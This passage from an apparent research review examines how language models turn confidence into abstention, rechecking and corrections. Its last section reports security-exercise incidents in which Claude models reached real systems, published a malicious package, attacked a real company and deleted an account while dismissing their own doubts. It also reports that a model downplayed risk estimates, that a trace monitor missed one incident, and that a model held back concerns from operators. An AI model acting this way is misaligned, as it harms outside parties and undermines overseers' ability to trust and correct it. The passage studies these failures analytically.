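For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's figure is about 96% when calculated from the printed weights, which means that it answered more readily than it should have. The 76% figure makes its compliance look almost perfect, but it leaves out the difficulty term, so it strictly applies only to questions that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs.

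Gemma's result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold, but its result with the selected paraphrase doesn't represent how it would respond to a typical instruction.

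Moon's own experiments suggest that many small models barely respond to changes in the confidence threshold. Moon tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

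Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means applying the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. By this test their control was poor, although two of the four model families also gave considerable weight to their own assessment of the answer.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not work much better. According to Moon's summary, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that abstention rates barely changed as the stated penalty rose.

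### How much of the problem is the threshold

These results indicate that part of the problem is the confidence threshold for answering. When forced to answer, GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek got between 64% and 68% of the questions right, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.75. Yet their abstention rates ranged from 44% to 82%. The confidence signals were too similar to explain such a large gap, so most of it probably comes from how each model turned confidence into a decision. Gemma's response to the paraphrases also suggests this, because rewording the instruction wouldn't have added any information about the questions.

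If a model answers too often because its threshold is too low, a different instruction or training reward might be enough to correct it. The model doesn't need to get better at detecting its own uncertainty. The cautious prompt in the second phase had probably already raised the thresholds, so the fitted values describe each model under that prompt rather than a fixed trait.

Moving a threshold can't make confidence better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, though. Compared with the first phase, GPT-4o's abstentions removed 229 wrong answers but also 337 correct ones. Abstaining on 566 random questions would have left the accuracy of its remaining answers at about 64%, and its actual choices raised this only to 69%. Koriat and Goldsmith's undergraduates gained about 30 points in accuracy by skipping questions and gave up far fewer correct answers, although the tasks were different.

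The study also provides little evidence about questions with missing information, because every question it used had a correct answer. A model could only be unsure which option was right, and never had to detect that a question was defective. In the ladder problem from AbstentionBench, a model could assume a length, work out the answer and be so confident in the matching option that a confidence threshold would not stop it from answering.

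### Acting on confidence in a game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested a wider range of models without asking them to report their confidence or telling them to be careful. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how well a simulated teammate did on earlier questions. It can then answer each new question itself or hand it to the teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that uses its confidence well should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

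Ackerman had already given the models the same questions without a teammate. He measured how well a model's success on a question in that test predicted its decision to answer, after controlling for visible features such as topic and length. Many models did better than chance, but few did so on all four sets of questions, and the highest correlation among the 17 model versions was only 0.3.

This could have been because the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Ackerman therefore also compared their decisions with how widely their earlier answer probabilities were spread, which tests whether a model uses its confidence signal, however accurate that signal is. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. It tended to be weaker for models in thinking mode, but they gave nearly all the probability to one option even when Ackerman sampled with some randomness, which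 left little variation to measure. That fits Welch and colleagues' finding that a reasoning trace can make the final answer look almost certain.

The models often relied on misleading cues as well. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, even though they were better than average at them. Some hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate who had been right every time, and GPT-5 in non-thinking mode was the most extreme case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team was more accurate than either member would have been alone. It gained 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

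An interim report on the same game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, separates a model's threshold for answering from how well its decisions track what it knows. Grok 3's decisions tracked its knowledge on all four sets of questions, but it delegated far too often. GPT-4.1 answered too often, and its decisions also tracked its knowledge less well than GPT-4o's did. Correcting the threshold would therefore help Grok 3 more directly than GPT-4.1, which also needs a better signal or better use of the one it has.

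Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a question from the earlier test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong, and asks for a different answer without revealing the previous one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because any change of prompt can change an answer, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told that its answer had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong, but even the best achieved only about half the possible improvement. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 were the only models whose success on both sets of questions Ackerman couldn't explain by simpler strategies, such as choosing at random. GPT-4.1 did well here despite its weak results in the Delegate Game, so anticipating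 an answer and judging whether it is right may be separate abilities.

### Deciding after a reasoning trace

Kumaran and colleagues studied short answers given without reasoning so that the uncertainty would come from recalling facts. This makes the experiment easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether a reasoning model's confidence also affects what it does.

Kumaran's follow-up partly fills this gap by testing four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in thinking mode. Each model reasoned, answered and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it received its own trace and answer and decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The benchmarks ranged from factual questions to Humanity's Last Exam, and abstention rates ranged from 4% to 46% across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In all 16, the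 models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16 in AUROC. This gap can arise even if the model honestly estimates its chance of being right. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, even if they predicted correctness poorly.

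In models without reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Some of what influenced the decision to abstain was therefore apparently unrelated to whether the answer was correct. This test is less informative for reasoning models, because the probability of their final answer captures little of the uncertainty in a long reasoning trace.

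The follow-up also gives reasoning models a separate chance to review a finished answer and withdraw it, which they normally lack. In an ordinary run, a model has to interrupt its reasoning or change course before it answers, and nothing prompts it to choose between committing and abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their steering method would work when uncertainty is spread across a long trace instead of concentrated at a single decision.

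## Doubt in the middle of reasoning: what makes a model check again

A model decides whether to answer or abstain at the end of a run, but while reasoning it repeatedly decides whether to continue or go back and check. Checking is also a form of control, and doubt should drive it. Two experiments from late 2026 tested whether it does by changing the amount of doubt and recording what the model did next. In large reasoning models, lowering an internal measure of confidence led to many more checks, but those checks corrected few answers. Smaller models without reasoning training rated their own mistakes as almost certainly correct, but they often went back over their work when a researcher inserted a low rating.

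### Checking an answer that doesn't change

For *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues collected about 9,400 traces from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a distilled DeepSeek R1. The questions covered maths, science and general knowledge. In each trace, the researchers marked the answer proposals, which are sentences that give an answer at a point where the model could reasonably stop. They counted "Therefore, I think the answer is X" as a proposal, but not "Maybe the answer is X".

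About 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the model proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. The few traces in which it changed its answer raised that average because they had many more proposals. Traces with a single answer still averaged 4.7 to 8.6 proposals, depending on the model, so the model typically reached an answer and then confirmed it several times. After 52% to 62% of proposals other than the last, the next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar. Cheng and colleagues use such words as a sign of backtracking, which means going back to revise or check earlier work.

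Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, had found the same habit in eight reasoning models on maths problems. They compared each answer in a trace with the one before it. The answer stayed the same in over 90% of comparisons, and in most cases fewer than 2% went from wrong to right. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

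The 2% figure understates how well models fix wrong answers because it includes comparisons that start from a correct answer, which can never count as corrections. A check that confirms a correct answer isn't necessarily wasted. The models also checked more often on easy problems than on hard ones, which is more telling because one would expect the opposite if doubt determined how much they checked.

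Some of this checking may be a habit that models learn from their training data. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after one to six answers. Training on six-answer traces raised accuracy by about 4 points compared with training on one-answer traces. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and later corrections contributed 0.3 points.

### Finding a direction for confidence

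To see whether confidence affects when a model stops, Cheng and colleagues paused each trace after a proposed answer and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They calculated the confidence rating by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the model gave 8 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each, the rating would be 8.5.

These confidence ratings were only weakly related to stopping. The rank correlation between the rating and whether the proposal was the last one was 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within traces. Because most proposals aren't the last, even a perfect relationship would have given correlations of only 0.59 and 0.57. The correlations fell to 0.01 and 0.13 in traces that ended in a wrong answer, where the ratings would have been most useful.

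The researchers then looked for a related signal in the hidden states. They split the proposals at the median rating and took 100 with high ratings and 100 with low ones. For each, they recorded the hidden state *h* at the end of the added sentence. The confidence direction is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = (1/|*M*⁺|) Σ *h*(*p*) − (1/|*M*⁻|) Σ *h*(*q*)

The first sum runs over the proposals *p* in the high-confidence set *M*⁺, and the second over the proposals *q* in the low-confidence set *M*⁻. If each hidden state consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for high confidence and (1, 2) for low, *v* would be (3, −1).

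For comparison, they built a backtracking direction the same way, from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. They then steered each model at a single token by adding or subtracting a vector as long as a typical hidden state, which is a strong intervention. The table shows the difference between the two effects.

| Model | Direction | Gap in chance of a backtracking word | Gap in stated confidence (0 to 9) |
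|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 58.5 points | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Backtracking | 55.6 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | 64.5 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 | Backtracking | 64.1 points | 1.2 |
| Distilled R1 | Confidence | 74.4 points | 6.1 |
| Distilled R1 | Backtracking | 81.4 points | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the purpose-built backtracking direction did, but the backtracking direction hardly changed stated confidence. This is what one would expect if confidence feeds into the decision to check, since changing a decision needn't change the judgement behind it. The two directions also correspond to different words. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction runs between "flawless" and "questionable", while the low end of the backtracking direction corresponds to "However" and "But".

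Later proposals tend to have higher ratings, so the confidence direction might only represent how far the trace has got. Cheng and colleagues tested this by choosing high- and low-confidence proposals from similar positions, which removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking.

### More checking, but few corrections

Cheng and colleagues also used weaker steering, which they kept applying after a proposal in the middle of a trace. Raising confidence shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed about four proposals, while lowering confidence added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points in either direction, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it steady. Doubling the strength of steering towards low confidence in Qwen3 added about 14,000 tokens and lowered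 accuracy by 41 points. Steering that strong usually makes a trace run to the length limit without giving an answer.

To see why moderate doubt made so little difference, Cheng and colleagues looked at proposals that could have turned out right or wrong. These were wrong proposals on problems for which the model had also proposed the right answer, and right proposals on problems for which it had also given a wrong final answer. These are the combined results for the three models.

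| Outcome | Confidence lowered | No steering | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal, right final answer | 18.3% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Right proposal, wrong final answer | 11.2% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

Lowering confidence corrected about 2 more wrong answers in every hundred and spoiled about 2 more right ones. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are consistent with accuracy staying flat. The extra doubt made the models recheck their answers without making them much better at identifying which ones needed to change. Even without steering, the models kept 72% to 80% of their wrong proposed answers as final answers.

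Steering also can't show that a model relies on this direction when it isn't being steered. In unsteered runs, the correlation between the hidden state's position along the confidence direction and stopping was 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen3, where the maximum possible was 0.87. In the distilled model it was zero. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 were trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the distilled model learned from another model's traces. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link, since three models are too few to establish this.

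Cheng and colleagues found that models sometimes settled for an answer, despite remaining doubt, because they had already spent so long on the problem. So high confidence may be enough to end the reasoning, but it isn't necessary.

### Earlier findings on self-correction

Researchers had already studied whether ordinary language models can correct themselves, usually by asking a model to review an answer it had just given. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) summarises the main results. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reviewing an answer often makes it worse. Tyen and colleagues found in the same year that models couldn't locate their own errors but could correct them when told where the errors were. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) therefore treats detecting, locating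 and correcting an error as separate abilities. Detecting and locating errors are forms of monitoring, while correcting them also depends on being able to do the task.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct an error because they can't or because nothing prompts them to. The benchmark puts the same error in two places. In one version, the user says that 1 + 1 is 3, and in the other the error is in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The measure, called the blind spot, is

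1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models often knew enough to correct the error but didn't.

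Those errors were planted. When Tsui presented the models' own errors as coming from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Every problem in the benchmark also contains an error, so it can't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon something correct. Theron's experiment measures this and also checks whether the models register any doubt of their own.

### Confidence that stays high at the first error

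Theron tested four instruction-tuned models that had no reasoning training: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters. The models solved maths problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in that step alone and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct.

Claude Opus 5.5 then identified the first wrong step in each solution. It had a reference solution but not the percentages. On a separate set of solutions with known errors, it found the exact step 85% of the time. Theron kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that the model had some chance of avoiding the errors. This left 2,017 solutions containing an error.

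At the first error, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was 95.1% for Qwen, 97.2% for Llama, 99.2% for Mistral and 99.9% for Phi-4. Llama's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. The other models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of errors.

The percentages therefore barely separated sound steps from bad ones. Llama's AUROC was 0.600 when Theron pooled all the steps, but this overstates how well it monitored its reasoning. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps were more likely to get that label, and the step number alone gave an AUROC of 0.708. When Theron compared only steps with the same number, Llama's AUROC fell to 0.561. The other models scored between 0.500 (Phi-4, exactly chance) and 0.537.

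### Inserting doubt after a step

Theron then cut the solutions off just after the first error and let the model continue. One version changed both percentages to 95%, and another changed both to 10%. A further version kept the model's own percentages and added a sentence such as "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error." The table shows how often the model then reached the right answer.

| Model | Own percentages | 95% | 10% | Sentence about an error |
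|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

Compared with a 95% rating, a 10% rating raised corrections by 3.7 points in Mistral and 22.5 in Phi-4, with the other two models in between. Both ratings have the same format, so the number itself must have made the difference, even though it doesn't show what is wrong with the step. When the 10% rating is compared with each model's own percentage instead, the gains are smaller for two of the models, at 7.4 points for Llama and 1.8 for Mistral.

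Theron repeated the test with a rule in the prompt that told the model to re-examine earlier steps if its confidence in the solution was below 50%. With the rule, a 10% rating led to corrections in 38.0% of cases for Qwen, 32.5% for Llama, 9.4% for Mistral and 38.5% for Phi-4. Even with a low confidence rating and an instruction to act on it, the models failed to correct most of the errors.

After a sound step, the same 10% rating reduced the share of solutions that still ended correctly. Without the rule, the share fell from 92.6% to 89.1% in Qwen and from 81.8% to 68.8% in Llama. The largest drop was in Llama with the rule, from 76.2% to 53.4%.

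### How often a warning has to be right

Whether to insert doubt depends on how reliably one can tell where the errors are. Suppose that a separate monitor flags suspicious steps and that each flag inserts a 10% rating. Let *G* be the gain in accuracy when the flagged step really is wrong, *L* the loss when it is sound, and *q* the share of flags that are right. The average change in accuracy for each flag is

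*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*

This is positive when *q*(*G* + *L*) is greater than *L*, so flagging helps only if

*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

This threshold has the same form as *c*/(*g* + *c*), the one for deciding whether to answer or stay silent.

With the rule in the prompt, *G* for Llama is 15.9 points and *L* is 22.8, so flags help only if more than 22.8/38.7 of them, or about 59%, are right. If 70 out of 100 flags are right, the flags rescue about 11.1 solutions and spoil about 6.8, for a net gain of about four. If only 50 are right, they rescue about 8 and spoil about 11.4, for a net loss of about three.

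| Model | *G*, *L* without the rule | Break-even | *G*, *L* with the rule | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3, 3.5 | 36% | 15.0, 5.8 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2, 13.0 | 56% | 15.9, 22.8 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7, 7.6 | 67% | 2.5, 11.0 | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5, 18.1 | 45% | 35.0, 9.1 | 21% |

The figures for Phi-4 are the least certain because they come from only 25 wrong steps and 18 sound ones. All of the thresholds are also based on the assumption that a 95% rating is normal. Using Llama's own percentages instead reduces *G* to 7.4 without the rule, and the break-even point would rise from 56% to 64% if *L* stayed the same. Theron didn't test the models' own percentages after sound steps, so the true loss could be different.

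The same calculation shows why Llama can't simply use its own drops in confidence to flag errors. Suppose there are 100 first errors and 500 sound steps. Confidence would drop by 10 points or more at about 9 of the errors and 20 of the sound steps. Only about 30% of those flags would be right, well below the break-even point, and they would miss more than 90% of the errors.

A separate monitor has a similar problem, because a long solution gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. In Theron's example, a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If the first error comes at step six, the chance of reaching it without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Theron counts the other 23% of solutions as lost. That is too pessimistic, because a false alarm doesn't always ruin a solution and lowers Llama's score by at most 22.8 points. With one false alarm in each of those cases, the overall loss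 would be closer to 5 points.

### Why this reverses the usual diagnosis

When information was missing, the models studied by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues seemed to detect a problem and then answer anyway, so control appeared to be at fault. Theron's models, by contrast, gave ratings that showed no sign of the error, but they changed course when someone else raised a doubt. Koriat and Goldsmith's students did something similar on deceptive questions, relying heavily on confidence that hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

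The models usually backtracked when given a low rating, whether or not the step was wrong. With the rule in the prompt, Llama backtracked in 92.3% of cases when the 10% rating followed an error and in 91.7% when it followed a sound step. Phi-4 backtracked in 83.5% of cases under both conditions. The models were following the rating and the instruction, with little sign that they had judged the step themselves. The result then depended on whether they could tell a real error from an imaginary one when they checked again, which is again a monitoring problem.

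These models may also detect more than their percentages show. Grünefeld and colleagues found that token-level uncertainty predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers to school maths problems were right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.783. For the same model in Theron's study, the lowest confidence rating in a solution predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.550. Part of the gap must come from the choice of problems, because Theron left out the easiest and hardest ones, which are the simplest to predict. Neither figure shows whether the hidden states register an error at the step where it happens.

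Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that asking a model to state its confidence can be a poor way to measure it. In traces with wrong final answers, stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with stopping in Olmo 3 and Qwen3 (0.09 and −0.03 on the balanced test set), while the confidence direction in the hidden states still had correlations with stopping of 0.36 and 0.58. Theron proposes showing a model its own steps in a fresh prompt and asking it to judge them. If it then found the errors, that would mean it is able to judge the steps but fails to do so while generating them.

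### Reasoning models and doubt in plain words

There are good reasons to doubt that Theron's diagnosis applies to reasoning models, which see a great deal of self-correction in training. Tsui found that the typical training example for ordinary models contained no words like "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large collections of reasoning traces contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on Tsui's benchmark. Phi-4, whose confidence never dropped noticeably at an error in Theron's test, reached the right answer after 32.5% of planted errors. Its reasoning version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did so after 70.7%.

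Planted errors may be unusually easy to catch, though. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of four reasoning models. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 43% of them on school maths problems and 82% on harder ones. Distilled versions of DeepSeek R1 openly corrected fewer than 6% on the school problems, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer even though the trace led to a wrong one. Phan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors. This pattern is the opposite of the gap in AbstentionBench, because the final answer corrects for an error that the trace doesn't mention.

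The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. When the smallest distilled model worked on school problems without interference, 17.5% of its traces reached a wrong conclusion, and only about one in nine of those still led to a right answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also used planted errors and found that models corrected them partway through in 27% of continuations. The rate therefore varies widely with the model and the method.

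Doubt expressed in words may also affect models differently from a percentage. In Theron's test without the rule, all four models made more corrections after the sentence about an error than after the 10% rating. But the sentence states that there is an error and names the step, which is more information than "10%" provides. Theron didn't test the sentence after correct steps, so its break-even point is unknown. Falsely telling a model that a step is wrong could well do more damage than giving it a low number.

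The closest evidence for reasoning models comes from a test in which Cheng and colleagues replaced the last proposal in a trace with a hedged version, such as "Perhaps the answer is X". This raised the chance that the next word would be a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points. Some of that increase came from the editing itself, since a neutral sentence raised the chance by 9.5 points in Qwen3. The models still finished reasoning within the next 256 tokens in 75% to 82% of cases, so most of the extra hesitation was brief.

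All of these experiments used problems that have an answer, so checking again could in principle correct a mistake. When a problem lacks the information needed to solve it, a model that responds to doubt only by checking again may keep repeating itself, as the models in Liu and colleagues' study often did.

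## Agents that met warning signs and carried on

A model that disregards its doubts about a maths problem gives a wrong answer. An agent that disregards its doubts may do real damage, because it can run programs and use other systems, and it may also leave the problem out of its report. Suppose a company asks an agent to add up its sales from three monthly files, and the file for March is missing. An agent that overlooks the gap has failed at monitoring, while one that notices it and makes up a figure for March has failed at control. The agent might also notice the gap and sensibly add up the two months it has, but then present the result as the total for the quarter, so the user wouldn't know that March was missing.

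In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published evidence of such failures in their own models, though it is often hard to tell which kind of failure a case shows.

### Four incidents in security tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's machine. The prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope. It stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the model alternated between reasoning and actions with no human involved.

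| Model | What it did | Doubt in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and accessed a security company's live database | Briefly suspected that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside systems, then stopped | Tested at length whether the internet was real and decided that it was a replica |
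| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional one, and deleted a user account | Knew the company was real but almost never questioned its permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked an outside system after losing access to its own target | Considered in 1% of its reasoning blocks that a system might be unrelated |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. It called them closer to operational failures because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

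### A doubt that lasted one step

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881 and had decided to upload a package to PyPI by about action 70. At action 81 it noted that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". Before its next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and carried on. When 15 outside systems later installed the package, it assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise.

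Going by the trace alone, this was a failure of monitoring, because the model acted on a wrong judgement. To find out whether Mythos 5 could have judged better, Anthropic showed each output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies concluded that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its reasoning blocks. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address whether it was real in the other 27%.

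This comparison probably overstates the bias. The original model's prompt gave it a good reason to expect a simulation, whereas the copies hadn't read that prompt and had to answer a direct question. But even a strong expectation should give way to repeated evidence against it. Suppose a model is 99% sure that its environment is simulated, then makes five independent observations, each three times as likely in a real environment. The odds that the environment is real rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of about 71%. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions on the real internet and never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

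The model's doubts also faded as the evidence grew. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% near the end of the run, just after a summary replaced earlier parts of the transcript, a step called compaction. The model's stated belief therefore depended heavily on the text it had accumulated.

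### Stated doubt that didn't change the action

Anthropic's replays are better evidence that control failed too. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from action 67, just before it committed to the upload, and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of the replays with added signs, roughly the same share as without them. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

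When an added line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. It could evidently use information about its surroundings, but it needed near certainty before stopping, which is far too much to require.

At action 81, Anthropic asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. Under Koriat and Goldsmith's rule, an action with a 95% chance of being harmless is worth taking only if the possible harm is less than 19 times the possible gain (0.95/0.05). Here the gain was progress in an exercise and the harm was an attack through a public software repository, so a 5% chance that the target was real should have been enough to stop the model.

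When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding, the model called its 5% estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. When it was asked the same question in cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, it dropped that admission and claimed certainty 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. The decision to continue seems to have influenced the model's judgement of the risk, when normally the judgement would determine the decision.

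The model stopped in 90% of replays when the context ended with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's previous actions create momentum to continue. The replays can't fully separate this effect from a lasting disposition to take such actions, because each replay begins with the misbehaviour already in the context.

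Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which turn hidden states into written descriptions, to look for doubt that the model hadn't written down. For 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but for 44 of them (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. These tools can invent details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

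In a later test, an automatic monitor that reads reasoning traces missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after writing that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show whether they would recognise a real environment.

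### Careful tests and a wrong conclusion

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, did more to resolve its doubt. After its target machine shut down on a timer, it spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real. Genuine security certificates suggested it was real, but some implausibly fast replies suggested a simulation. The model concluded it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

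The model was right to check when it had doubts, so its mistake at this stage was in how it weighed the evidence. A separate copy of the model, shown the same observations one at a time, classed 66% of them as signs of a real system. In the original trace, the model classed 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original conclusion was typical.

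Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. However, when Anthropic replayed the run from this point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer. The model always stopped when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real.

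The model also carried on partly because it hadn't been told it could stop. In another set of replays, Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. When the replay started from the point where the model had been deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

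The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised this and tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. Up to this point, both its monitoring and its control were sound, and because the environment didn't let it quit, it was under something like forced report. It later attacked someone else's system, and being unable to quit doesn't excuse that.

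### No doubt about permission

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and it never took the internet for a simulation. It assumed that the site was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. When Anthropic asked whether the target was a real company, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure.

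In its trace, the model almost never considered the important question of whether it had permission. In replays of key moments, it questioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time. This incident is therefore best classed as a monitoring failure, even though the model was right that the company was real.

Anthropic's edits to the transcript support this classification.

| Added to the transcript | Replays in which the model acted on the real site |
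|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model already believed the company was real, so more proof of that did not change its behaviour, but information about permission did. Theron's models likewise often changed course when someone else raised the doubt.

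When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had granted it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model also conceded every time that it lacked permission. This doesn't show that the model had been hiding a doubt, because the questions themselves pointed to the problem.

The early Opus 4.6 mostly failed to notice a problem, but it briefly noticed one and carried on. In its trace, it never questioned whether it had authorization, and in 87% of its reasoning blocks it described the attacks as aimed at the exercise's own systems. At action 904 it wrote that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge, but it later went back to treating them as if they were.

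Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check Anthropic's interpretation of that run. For the other incidents, readers have only selected excerpts and percentages, many of which come from language models that Anthropic used as graders. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

### Obstacles missing from the report

These incidents provide little evidence about whether a model tells its user about a doubt, because nobody was reading while the model worked. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question said the answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. The model may also have taken the promise of privacy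 as a hint that there was something to admit.

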